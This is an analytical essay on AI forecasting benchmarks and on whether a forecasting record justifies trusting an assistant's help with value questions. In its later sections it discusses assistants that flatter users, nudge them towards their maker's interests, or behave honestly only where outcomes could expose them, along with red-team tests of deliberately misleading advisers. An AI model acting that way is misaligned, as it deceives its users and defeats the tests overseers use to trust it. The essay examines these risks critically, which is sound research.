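News can mislead a system even when no information from after the forecast date leaks in. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested small open models on 500 resolved questions, using an archive that contained only articles collected before each forecast date. One model's score worsened from 0.159 without news to 0.250 with it. Its average forecast was 20% when the search found nothing relevant and 46% when it kept three to five articles, although only 15% of the events happened. Lu and Zhang also found that adding false articles supporting one answer moved forecasts towards that answer, and that adding more of them moved forecasts further.

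The models probably err by treating each article as separate evidence. Suppose an event has a 15% chance, and a report of it is twice as likely to appear if the event will happen than if it won't. One report raises the chance to about 26%. Five independent reports would raise it to about 85%, but five articles that repeat the same source should leave it at about 26%.

Larger systems can clearly benefit from news. In the live test by Alur and colleagues, removing search worsened the Brier score from 0.100 to 0.361. But a good average score from a period of mostly accurate reporting is little assurance that a system will do well on a question where many outlets repeat the same mistake.

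### What a sound test needs

The simplest protection against leakage is to use live questions and wait for the answers. If waiting is impractical, El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a saved copy of the web from the forecast date. Zhang and Stadie suggest estimating how much leakage inflates a score by comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes.

The results should also show the score a system would get by copying any market price or crowd forecast it receives. Withholding the price doesn't prevent copying if the system can search for it.

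The number of questions matters more than the size of most leaderboards suggests. Cassi leads the superforecasters by about 0.005. Judging by the spread in Dominus's figures for the superforecasters, confirming a lead that small would take more than 700 shared questions, but only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. The questions should also be reasonably independent. If fifty questions all depend on one evenly matched election, and two reckless forecasters assign 100% probability to opposite outcomes, one of them will get a perfect score.

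Human forecasters and language models should answer the same questions on the same day, as the Pros and bots do in the Metaculus series, and their forecasts should get the same statistical treatment. The AIA Forecaster's final step moves its probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. This improved its score from 0.114 to 0.108, which moved it from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead. When Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, their system stayed ahead.

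A test of an assistant also needs a group of people who see the market price but have no assistant. If this group forecasts as well as the assistant's users, the assistant may only be passing on a number that anyone could look up.

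## Does forecasting skill carry over to questions that resolve late or never?

The best AI systems have scored as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. But people making decisions often want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another, or how things will stand in twenty years. These questions resolve late, only in part, or never, so they are the forecasting questions most like questions about values. The table lists four types, starting with the easiest to check.

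| Type | Example | What resolves it | Evidence on skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-range | Will the rail strike end by Friday? | The event, within weeks or months | The best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people |
| Conditional | If the strike lasts past Friday, will fares rise this year? | The event, but only if the condition comes true | Models did markedly worse than on ordinary questions |
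| Long-range | Will Americans catch half as many colds by 2040? | The event, after years or decades | A few results for people; for AI, simulations and old data |
| Causal | Would a longer strike make fares rise? | No single event; replaying a simulated world comes closest | Pilot tests in a strategy game |

### Conditional questions

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election and a 10% chance if they lose. The Democrats win, and there is no crash. The first forecast gets a squared error of 0.09. The second can't be scored because the Democrats didn't lose, so the forecaster could have said 90% without penalty. Yet people usually want to know the difference between the two probabilities, and only one of them can ever be checked against what happened.

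Conditional questions are even harder to test when their conditions are unlikely. If each condition has a 1.5% chance of coming true, researchers need about 1,000 questions to get 15 they can score. Prediction markets have to refund every bet whose condition fails, which is one reason they have been slow to offer such questions.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested language models on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The models seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. Forecasting experts who spoke to the blog expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. A new benchmark should give a better measure within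 months.

The nearest published result is older. In the original ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues paired up questions and asked models for the probability of all four combinations: both events happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. Combinations avoid the problem of the unseen branch, because each one either happens or doesn't. They also imply a conditional forecast, since

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

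On ordinary questions, the best model trailed the superforecasters by 0.026 (0.122 against 0.096). With combinations included, the gap was 0.054 (0.130 against 0.076). The superforecasters never saw the combinations. Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate forecasts as if the paired events were independent, which if anything understates how well the superforecasters would have done. A model could have used the same shortcut, so its poor score looks partly like confusion about the task. These were 2024 models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

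### Causal questions

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision. In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the company asked Claude Opus 5, a language model, how likely an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion would be with and without a US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems, passed before the end of 2026. Its forecasts were 62% with the law and 8% without it.

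A legislator might conclude that a pause makes disaster eight times as likely, but the model's explanation was different. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that Congress would act only after some great shock, which would probably also bring the damage. The following numbers are invented, but they reproduce both forecasts:

| Situation | Chance of this situation | Chance the law passes | Chance of disaster with the law | Chance of disaster without it |
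| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shock | 2% | 70% | 66% | 80% |
| No shock | 98% | 0.1% | 5% | 7.5% |

The law makes disaster less likely in both rows. But if we learn that it passed, there is a 93% chance that a shock came first, so the chance of disaster is 0.93 × 66% + 0.07 × 5%, or about 62%. If it didn't pass, there was almost certainly no shock, and the chance of disaster is about 8%. If someone could impose the law without waiting for a shock, the chance of a shock would stay at 2%, and the chance of disaster would be 0.02 × 66% + 0.98 × 5%, or about 6%, compared with 9% without the law.

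In symbols, with X for the law, Y for the disaster and s for the background situation:

Conditional: P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, s) P(s | X)

Causal: P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, s) P(s)

The notation do(X) means that someone intervenes from outside to make X happen. The two sums differ only in their weights. The conditional sum weights each situation by how likely it is given that the law has passed, while the causal sum uses how likely it is before anyone decides.

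The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten suggested building causal forecasts in roughly this way. Ten yes-or-no background factors would give 1,024 situations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The sum is right only if the factors include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome. The method also needs a conditional forecast for every situation, and models have been bad at conditional forecasts.

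FutureSearch tries to get causal answers by telling its system to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option. The company limits the method to cases where one person decides, supplies the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Those conditions suit a grant-maker reviewing an application, but not a vote in Congress, and FutureSearch says it did not fix its own example. As evidence, it offers the system's record on ordinary questions and its own reading of the system's reasoning, neither of which shows that the causal forecasts are right.

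### Replaying a game with one thing changed

Drug trials can estimate average effects because they have many patients, but nobody can run the same year of American politics twice. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have therefore turned to Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which rival peoples found cities, discover technologies and fight wars. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) have computer players play to turn 60, then give the forecaster a report on the game so far and ask about later turns, such as whether a people called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The computer players then continue the game, which resolves the questions.

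For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run. So far they have either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made one forecast before learning of the change and another after, and the researchers compared both with what happened in the altered game. All nine models did better on average when they knew about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

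This is a modest achievement, since a forecast can move in the right direction and still be poor. In another check with Claude Opus 4.5, adding an empty condition left the model's Brier score almost unchanged, at 0.165 against 0.169, while the switch to a republic worsened it to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But they don't make clear which version of the game supplied the outcomes used to calculate the 0.360. If it was the altered version, the model would have done better by answering 50% every time. If it was the original, we should expect a worse score, because the forecasts were for a different version of the game.

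The plan goes further than these pilots. With enough games, researchers could compare a model's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts in the same setting and measure how much accuracy drops from one type to the next. Lee and colleagues have not yet released the conditional part. They also score each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so luck in the later turns can hide or exaggerate the effect of a change. They propose replaying each position many times with different random numbers to measure how often an outcome follows.

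Astral Codex Ten argues that although the real world is harder to forecast than a game, the drop in skill between types of question may be similar in both. That's possible, but Freeciv and its computer players follow fixed rules, and a model can presumably learn from the game's manuals what becoming a republic does. A real legislature's opponents would change their plans in response to a new law, and much of the law's effect may depend on how.

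### Long-range questions

Superforecasters keep their advantage over ordinary forecasters for most of a year. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which the *Economist* article in the Hindustan Times describes, they could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as the others could 60 days ahead.

Evidence on longer-range forecasts is scarce. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or the economy ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead. A later study by Tetlock and colleagues, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), is more encouraging. Sempere notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making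 sense of AI progress* that the study's experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07 on forecasts 25 years ahead.

The study covered things that change slowly, and it is easy to score well on events that rarely happen, so the experts' score of 0.07 is less impressive than it looks beside the scores in short-range tournaments. If 7.6% of the events had occurred, someone who knew only that figure and answered every question with it would also have scored 0.07. The score therefore shows that some long-range questions are predictable, but it is much weaker evidence of the experts' skill.

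Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, also explains how success on short-range questions could teach the wrong habits. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a worldwide pandemic each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year scores 0.0004 worse than a rival who says 0% in each year without one. The chance of ten such years in a row is 82%, so anyone choosing between the two by their ten-year records would usually pick the rival, who is the worse forecaster. When a pandemic does come, the rival scores 0.04 worse that year, which cancels about a century of small gains.

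Forecasters with strong short-range records also disagree about the distant future. Sempere's group expected more transformation from AI than did the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute had chosen for a study of existential risk.

Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence that a long-range forecast is right. When Alexander asked about the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, the forecasts were 7% from FutureSearch's system, 8.8% from Preseen's and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster. They may all be right, but the forecasters may also share a method that works for questions about next month and fails for questions about 2040.

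No AI system has a 25-year forecasting record, but a simulation can shorten the wait for results. In the strategy game Freeciv, the nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, then improved slightly to 0.264 at 210 turns. The last two scores are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models that forecast best in the real world forecast best in the game. They ranked 30 models on Freeciv and on ForecastBench's questions about data series, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns, and 0.48 at 210. So skill on real questions carried over to an unfamiliar world, but much more reliably for questions about its near future.

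Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a kind of long-range question on which more capable models do worse. They asked for a range of values instead of a yes-or-no probability, and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the true value is at most z, y is the true value, and the bracket is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula in effect adds up the Brier scores for the question "will it be at most z?" over every possible z. A range that extends far too high therefore gets a much worse score than one that is slightly too high.

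On 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, language models with higher general capability scores forecast better two weeks ahead (rank correlation +0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41, 95% interval −0.69 to −0.03). As cases accelerated, the more capable models raised the top of their forecast range to follow the curve, but then the outbreak ended. The same reversal appeared in simulated epidemics. When the series grew steadily before crashing, the more capable models kept their advantage, so the problem seems to be fast growth that ends suddenly.

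Knowledge of such breaks did not reliably improve forecasts. When asked directly about historical cases of hyperinflation, models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 attempts, but telling them the subject did not improve the pattern in their forecasts. One model forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices mentioned that a currency reform could stop the inflation, but still followed the trend and gave central estimates about seven million times too high. Telling models the country and start date did fix the pattern for COVID-19, though they may have been recalling the outcome rather than forecasting it.

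Yes-or-no questions hide this failure. Two models that both give a 90% chance that cases will exceed 1,000 get the same Brier score, even if one expects at most 5,000 and the other allows for 5 million. The more capable models did better on Freeciv's yes-or-no questions, as they do on ForecastBench, which has only questions of that kind. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark captures "only one slice of forecasting ability".

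### Forecasting AI itself

AI progress has kept surprising people with good general forecasting records. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 participants forecast long-term dangers to humanity and some nearer-term events. By mid-2025, 38 of the nearer-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups clearly beat educated members of the public.

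Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored much higher than participants expected on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY tests. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* reports that superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. These averages leave out any advances that the forecasters rightly doubted, but they do show that the experts were less surprised by what happened. The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply sceptical of all technology.

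Later forecasts erred in the same direction. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that season's Metaculus Cup, and one won in September. That summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten cites that forecast as an example of forecasters underestimating the speed of AI progress.

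Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the present case. In most fields, this works better than reasoning from a broad theory. The blog suggests that this method may have caused errors in forecasts about AI, where the theory that more computing power and data steadily produce better models may have been the better guide.

One small example fits this explanation. In 2025, the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. Bastani and colleagues extended a straight line through past scores and estimated November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute judged in July 2026 that parity had probably arrived, a few months earlier than even the straight-line estimate.

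Some experts don't think the underestimates of AI progress from 2022 to 2026 need a special explanation. Events given a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time, and different AI capabilities tend to advance together. Suppose forecasters give three test results a 10% chance each. If the results are independent, all three will occur one time in a thousand. If one underlying cause drives them all, all three will occur one time in ten. On this view, the underestimates count as roughly one unlucky miss, and forecasters should do better on AI in future.

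This reply is good for forecasts made at the same time, like those from 2022, but less convincing for those from 2026, when forecasters had already seen several years of surprises and could have adjusted. Still, two forecasts from one summer are not much evidence, and collections of forecasting failures leave out the successes. To settle the matter, we would need a full list of AI forecasts from each year, including those that were too high.

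Instructions haven't corrected the bias so far. When researchers tell an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly, it raises its probabilities on all AI questions without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.

General ability carried over to some of these harder questions. Models ranked in partly the same order in Freeciv as on real-world questions, and trained forecasters beat the public in the 2022 tournament. But the forecasters with stronger general credentials did worse on fast-growing series whose trend broke and on questions about AI. Their average scores on other questions did not predict this, and researchers discovered it only when the outcomes were known.

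## What is the argument for trusting a proven forecasting aid on values?

Forecasters found out that they had underestimated AI progress because the results came in. No result will ever come in on how you should divide $20,000 between your brother and a charity. Anyone who consults an assistant about that because it has a good forecasting record is trusting it beyond the range of its tests. People often do this sensibly with instruments and advisers. The argument for doing it here has four premises:

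1. On questions whose answers people can check, they judge better with the assistant than without it.
2. The assistant helps them through general habits of reasoning, such as looking for the best objection or breaking a problem into parts.
3. Thinking well about values uses the same habits.
4. Nothing specific to values cancels the gain.

If all four claims are true, people will also make better judgments about values with the assistant's help, but the claims are hard to establish. Experiments can test the first. The second is already doubtful, because an assistant instructed to forecast badly helped people about as much as one instructed to forecast well. The third is about what reflection involves. The fourth is that a certain kind of problem doesn't exist, which no single experiment can show.

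*Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (Cummins, 1998) describes scientific prediction as projecting what we know onto unknown cases, which requires a theory that captures some pattern in the known ones. The projection is only as convincing as the observations and the theory behind it. In this argument, the forecasting record supplies the observations, and premises 2 and 3 are the theory. Another thousand resolved forecasting questions would strengthen the record but add little support for the theory.

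### Versions of the argument

The researcher Carl Shulman gave the fullest version of the argument in a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The host, Rob Wiblin, could see how to train an AI system on questions that are later settled by events, but asked where the feedback would come from on a question like "what is the good?" Shulman proposed testing rules of reasoning instead of individual answers.

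You write the rules in plain language. One rule might require the system to check whether it would accept the same argument if the political sides were swapped, and another might require it to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. You then have AI systems follow different rules on questions with knowable answers and see which rules help. You keep the final set small and simple, because a long enough rulebook could just contain the answers its writers wanted. You also train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and tighten the rules until it can't. Then you apply the rules to the hard questions.

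Shulman's example of a proven rule is the Registered Report, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan, before there are any results. Only about half the findings in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the work, but Registered Reports seem to hold up about as well as they should. Shulman also suggests testing whether a system given only what people knew in 1900 would anticipate quantum mechanics. This test would be halfway between easy questions and philosophy, because the evidence would be thin, as it is in philosophy, but we know the answer.

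Lukas Finnveden makes a narrower proposal in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). For forecasts of tomorrow's news, there is enough data to train a system on outcomes alone, and the system may pick up tricks that nobody can put into words. For forecasts more than a year ahead, Finnveden expects no outcomes to train on. The proposal is therefore that researchers use forecasts one to twelve months ahead as a "lab" for learning which arguments and ways of working with an AI lead people to accurate forecasts.

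Finnveden wants this lab to produce lessons that people can understand. Someone who learns that arguments from analogy tend to work badly can consider whether that should still be true over twenty years, which nobody could do with a 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for unknown reasons. But the lab is meant to improve long-range forecasting, where there is still a fact to get right. Finnveden also says that better AI reasoning would help moral deliberation, though he gives separate reasons for that.

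Irving and Askell wanted to test the people who judge debates between AI systems. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* they took some hope from the finding that brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later. They also wrote that expertise in a subject often fails to carry over to other fields, but that the ability to evaluate an argument might. They worried most that a scheme that doesn't work would pass an experiment.

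Shulman wants to carry over a set of rules, Finnveden a set of lessons, and Irving and Askell a human skill. The four-premise argument depends on carrying over something less well defined, the benefit that arises when a particular person talks to a particular model. None of these writers claims that a good forecasting record is enough to show that this benefit carries over.

### A telescope tested on towers

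When Galileo reported mountains on the moon in 1610, his opponents could reply that the telescope had produced them. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, quotes Cummins, who says the right response was "to point the telescope at something of known size, shape, distance, color" and check for distortions. If the telescope shows a tower accurately, you have some reason to believe what it shows on the moon. Similarly, if tests show that an assistant helps people forecast, we would have some reason to trust its help with values, where we can't check its answers against outcomes.

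Cummins used the story to attack philosophers' reliance on intuitions, their immediate judgments about imagined cases. He argued that to calibrate intuitions you would need some other access to the right answers, probably a complete theory of the subject, and that you would then no longer need the intuitions. He concluded that intuition is "epistemologically useless, since it can be calibrated only when it is not needed". An assistant for values seems to be in the same position, because anyone able to mark its answers wouldn't need to ask it.

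Irikefe replies that almost nothing could pass such a strict test. An optician who checks your eyesight with a chart relies on their own eyesight, and anyone who checked the optician's eyesight relied on theirs. At some point people have to trust a faculty that nobody has independently verified.

A better reply to Cummins is that Galileo didn't need to know the answers for the whole sky. In *Intuition & Calibration* (2012), Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues say that we can justify trusting an instrument in new territory by combining a set of cases where we can check it with a theory of the instrument that explains why it should work elsewhere too. They call this extrapolative calibration.

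The second part of the argument matters more than the telescope story suggests. Irikefe cites the philosopher Edouard Machery, who points out that people could compare the telescope's view of a tower with the tower, but had nothing to compare with its view of a lunar crater. An opponent named Martin Horky said that observations of the heavens might be different in kind. Trusting the telescope on craters meant assuming that light from the moon goes through the lenses in the same way as light from a tower, which turned out to be a very good assumption. Trusting the assistant on values means assuming that whatever makes it useful on a question about inflation also makes it useful on a question about what you owe your brother, and we have no theory like optics to support that.

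The telescope is also a favorable precedent, because we remember it for having been right. We know it was right because people later had better telescopes and eventually went to the moon. We are less likely to hear about instruments that did well on towers and badly on the sky. We also have no comparable way to check an answer to a values question, such as the one about your brother.

Weinberg and colleagues concluded that philosophers did not yet have a good way to calibrate their intuitions, though they might one day. As Irikefe explains their view, ordinary intuitions have a decent record, but no theory shows that it extends to philosophy. There is such a theory for the intuitions of experts and for carefully considered ones, but their record is not yet adequate. Irikefe thinks a theory does extend the record of ordinary intuitions to some philosophical cases. We judge a philosopher's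 example with the same abilities we use in daily life to tell whether somebody knows something or is being cruel, so we can trust those judgments when the example could easily happen. We should be more careful with examples in which people split in two or travel by teleporter. Irikefe still relies on experiments to settle whether a given case produces reliable judgments.

If Irikefe is right, the argument for the assistant is also stronger on familiar questions. Millions of people have dealt with lending money to relatives and written about it. The same isn't true of comparing the claims of people alive today with those of people who might live in ten thousand years, and the daily habits behind premise 3 have never been practiced on such comparisons.

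### Why moral experts have no track record

People usually judge human advisers by their record. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can use an expert's record, since a novice by definition can't tell which of the expert's answers are right. His solution is that a novice may be unable to assess a statement at one time but able to assess it at another. Only an astronomer can now assess the statement "There will be an eclipse of the sun on April 22, 2130 ..." but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check it by looking up. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, novices can infer, without learning any astronomy, that this person has a way of knowing that they lack.

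A forecasting tournament checks many predictions against what happened, but no later event shows whether an answer to a moral question was right. In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi called the resulting difficulty the credentials problem. People who need moral advice don't know enough to tell whether it is correct, so they can't identify moral experts even if such experts exist.

Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) starts from the related observation that people happily take an expert's word on medicine or tax but find it odd to take someone's word on right and wrong. This is puzzling for anyone who thinks moral questions have correct answers as medical questions do. One possible explanation is the lack of an independent check. Another, from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that deferring on a moral question feels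 like deferring to someone no better placed than you are.

The second explanation suggests a sensible way to divide the work with an assistant. A long forecasting record is good evidence that the assistant can judge better than you whether your brother will find work by spring. It doesn't show that the assistant can judge better what you owe him, so the record gives you no reason to defer on that question.

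McGrath's later work makes the contrast less sharp. Phillips (2020), in *Moral Knowledge*, a review of McGrath's book of the same name, reports the book's working hypothesis that we can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways we acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, and that the same obstacles can stop us. If so, a moral adviser differs from a weather forecaster only in degree, though the difference would still be large because the forecaster's predictions are checked against the weather every day.

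Goldman also shows how trust can extend from experts with a track record to experts without one. A proven expert can vouch for others, and people whom a proven expert has trained probably have similar knowledge and methods. This second inference works when training passes on the methods. The assistant you chat with may be closely related to the system that did well in the tournament, but developers who turn a forecasting system into a pleasant conversational product train it further, for other purposes. That training can change its methods.

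Agreement between assistants could serve as a credential instead, but as Goldman argues about experts, agreement counts for less when they have influenced one another or all learned from the same source. Shulman expects that if people of every party and religion trained AI systems for predictive accuracy and could read what the systems really believe, the systems would give the same answers, much as scientists of every religion agree about the dinosaurs. That agreement would impress even people who couldn't follow the details. But language models learn from much the same text, so if five of them agree that family comes first, their answers may just reflect what people tend to write.

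An assistant's defenders can answer that they want it to help people think and never asked anyone to defer to it. That distinction is fair in principle, but Jones and colleagues found that people who never learn the right answers follow a consistently wrong adviser at least as often as a consistently right one. People who use an assistant this way may therefore defer to it without deciding to.

### How much a passed test should reassure you

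Suppose you think an assistant is as likely as not to be good on values, meaning that its help would generally leave people with better-considered judgments. Suppose also that an assistant that is good on values has a 0.9 chance of passing a forecasting test. This one passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is good on values is now

P(good | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × b)

where b is the chance that an assistant that is bad on values would pass the same test.

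| Chance that a bad assistant passes (b) | Probability it is good, after a pass | Probability it is good, after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The good assistant's chance of passing is the same in every row, but as b rises, a pass goes from strong evidence to no evidence. In this setting, claiming that reliability transfers from forecasts to values means claiming that b is low. In the middle row, where b is 0.7, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass, so the forecasting test is a reasonable way to rule assistants out but a poor way to certify them.

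Whether b is low depends on why the bad assistants are bad on values. If an assistant is bad on values because it reasons badly, it will also forecast badly and usually fail the test. But an assistant that reasons well can forecast as well as any and still flatter its users or nudge them towards its maker's opinions. Suppose half of the bad assistants are poor reasoners that pass 20% of the time, and the other half are good reasoners that flatter or nudge and pass 90% of the time. Then b is 0.55, and a pass raises the probability only to 0.62.

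As models improve, there will be fewer poor reasoners. If nine in ten of the bad assistants are good reasoners with a slant, b, the chance that a bad assistant passes, rises to 0.83, and a pass raises the probability that an assistant is good only from 0.50 to 0.52. Progress in forecasting could therefore make a good forecasting score less informative about values, because almost every assistant would have one.

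More forecasting tests won't fix this, because they make you surer only that the assistant can forecast, which you already believed. Suppose 90% of good assistants and 70% of bad ones forecast very well, and those assistants pass every test. Then any assistant that passes the first test will pass the other nine too, and the probability that it is good on values stays at 0.56. If you instead treated the ten passes as independent pieces of evidence, with b at 0.7, you would be more than 92% sure that it was good on values.

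These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured b, and measuring it directly would require a way to tell which assistants are bad on values, which we lack. The best anyone can do is use indirect tests or argue about why an assistant might go wrong. The main objections to the four premises are arguments of that kind.

### Is there anything to be right about?

A forecasting aid helps people get closer to the truth. If there is no truth about values, it is unclear what "better" means in the argument's conclusion. How serious this problem is depends on what you think values are.

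Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes, so the argument makes sense to them. Goldman, for example, defines experts as people who have many true beliefs and few false ones in their field and can work out answers to new questions. A realist can apply that definition to ethics. The assistant could then be a moral expert or a moral fool, and the only problem is that we would have a hard time finding out which.

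On another view, the right answer for you is the one you would endorse after informed and careful thought. The philosopher John Rawls described a method for finding that answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, you begin with judgments you made in good conditions for moral thinking, then look for general principles that fit them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, you revise one or the other until they agree.

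This view suits the argument best, because it turns a question of value into something like a forecast of what you would approve of if you knew more and thought for longer. But the condition in that forecast is never met, since nobody finishes thinking with all the facts. Models have done much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and nobody can check their answers to this one. There may also be more than one right answer. If you start with your duties to your brother and work outwards, you may settle on a different answer than if you had started with the strangers, without making a mistake either way.

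A third possibility is that reflection creates values instead of discovering them. On this view, there was no fact about how much your brother's claim mattered to you before you thought about the money, and you created one by deciding. An assistant that guides your thinking therefore helps create the answer. Two assistants could lead you to opposite conclusions, and you could sincerely endorse either one without having been misled. Because there is no existing answer to get right, an assistant's record of accuracy gives you no reason to trust its guidance here.

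The best reply is that even on this view people can reflect badly. They can rely on false beliefs about what the charity does, contradict themselves, or adopt a conclusion because they are tired and the assistant is insistent. An assistant could help people avoid these mistakes without knowing any moral truths. Irving and Askell similarly think debate can make sense even for someone who relies on intuition and emotion.

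I think this reply works as a defense of the assistant's help with facts and consistency, but it requires giving up the idea that the assistant could be right about the final judgment in the way it was right about inflation.

### Prediction without care

Training on outcomes rewards a system only for its predictions. Two assistants with identical forecasts get identical scores, even if one would steer a conversation about your brother towards whatever keeps you talking. In Finnveden's example, an AI system that learns to predict share prices might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses, but its developers would see only its predictions.

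Competence doesn't remove bias in human experts either. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An assistant's maker has interests too. Shulman imagines asking ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI and getting an answer that suits OpenAI.

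One reply is that an adviser doesn't have to care about you. A good tax accountant can be indifferent to your happiness as long as the advice is honest and you decide what you want. On this view, we need the assistant to be honest, and researchers can test for honesty. Finnveden proposes having a team make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible on medium-range forecasts, to see whether the people it advises notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, we should assume that a scheming system could mislead them about the distant future as well. Tests like this check for bad faith directly, so they could catch some of the slanted assistants that an accuracy test misses.

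These tests have a gap, which Finnveden partly acknowledges. A system that can mislead people in them could probably also mislead people about short-term events, in rare, high-stakes situations that it can recognise. Questions about values are very easy to recognise, so an assistant could be scrupulous whenever an outcome might expose it and less scrupulous when someone asks a values question, such as one about a brother.

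Honesty about each fact may not be enough either. Shulman describes journalism that makes readers hate a group by reporting one true story after another about its members' misdeeds, although they behave no worse than anyone else. Shulman proposes asking readers questions with known answers to see whether the article has made their beliefs less accurate. An assistant could similarly turn you against your brother by mentioning every loan he failed to repay and none of the times he drove you to hospital. A researcher could test whether you now overestimate how often he defaults. But even with every fact right, you might care about him less than you would after a fairer conversation, and Shulman's test can't detect that because there is no known answer for how much you should care.

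### Mistakes that nothing exposes

An overconfident forecaster eventually gets a bad score and has a reason to change, but someone who gives too much or too little weight to family may never get any sign of the mistake. Even if an assistant's habits start out sound, nothing keeps them sound or warns users when they drift once people use it for questions about values.

Shulman's best answer comes from history. Moral positions usually come with factual claims that can be checked. People who wanted to keep women out of a profession argued that women didn't want to enter it and that society would be worse off if they did. The divine right of kings depended on the claim that God had given kings a mandate. As such claims lost credibility, the values that rested on them changed too. Shulman expects better reasoning to continue this process, and expects every existing ideology to lose something as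 a result.

The history is good evidence that events can correct values indirectly, but weaker evidence that the changes were improvements. Shulman says that we have liked how society adjusted its values, but we already hold the adjusted values. A society that had drifted in another direction would probably also approve of the result. We therefore can't use approval after the fact to judge whether a method of reflection is reliable, though this is no reason to doubt that women should be allowed to be doctors.

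Shulman also describes how an assistant could make things worse. Few people would buy a service that promised to lie to them, but someone who regards their religion or politics as beyond question might notice that honest AI systems tend to weaken people's commitment to it, and ask an assistant to help them stay faithful. The assistant would then reason normally about whether some code will run or a tap will turn on, but quite differently about the user's religion or politics. It could pass any forecasting test that avoided that subject. This is the clearest counterexample to premise 4, and it doesn't require malice from the assistant, which is doing what its user asked. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's understanding overall.

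Irving and Askell suggest a less dramatic way for the gain to disappear. They think of debate as an amplifier, which improves a judge who is willing to give up a bias once someone points it out and worsens one who enjoys having the bias confirmed. There may be a threshold of ability between the two, though they call this only an intuition. People can check their forecasting scores to see which side of the threshold they are on, but they have no such scores for values, so someone below it would feel that the conversations were going very well.

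Their fallback for AI systems is to do nothing and let people deliberate further when a question depends on a disagreement the system can't settle. That is often good advice for a person too, but it's less useful when your brother's landlord wants an answer by Friday, because waiting is then also a decision.

### Which parts of the help carry over

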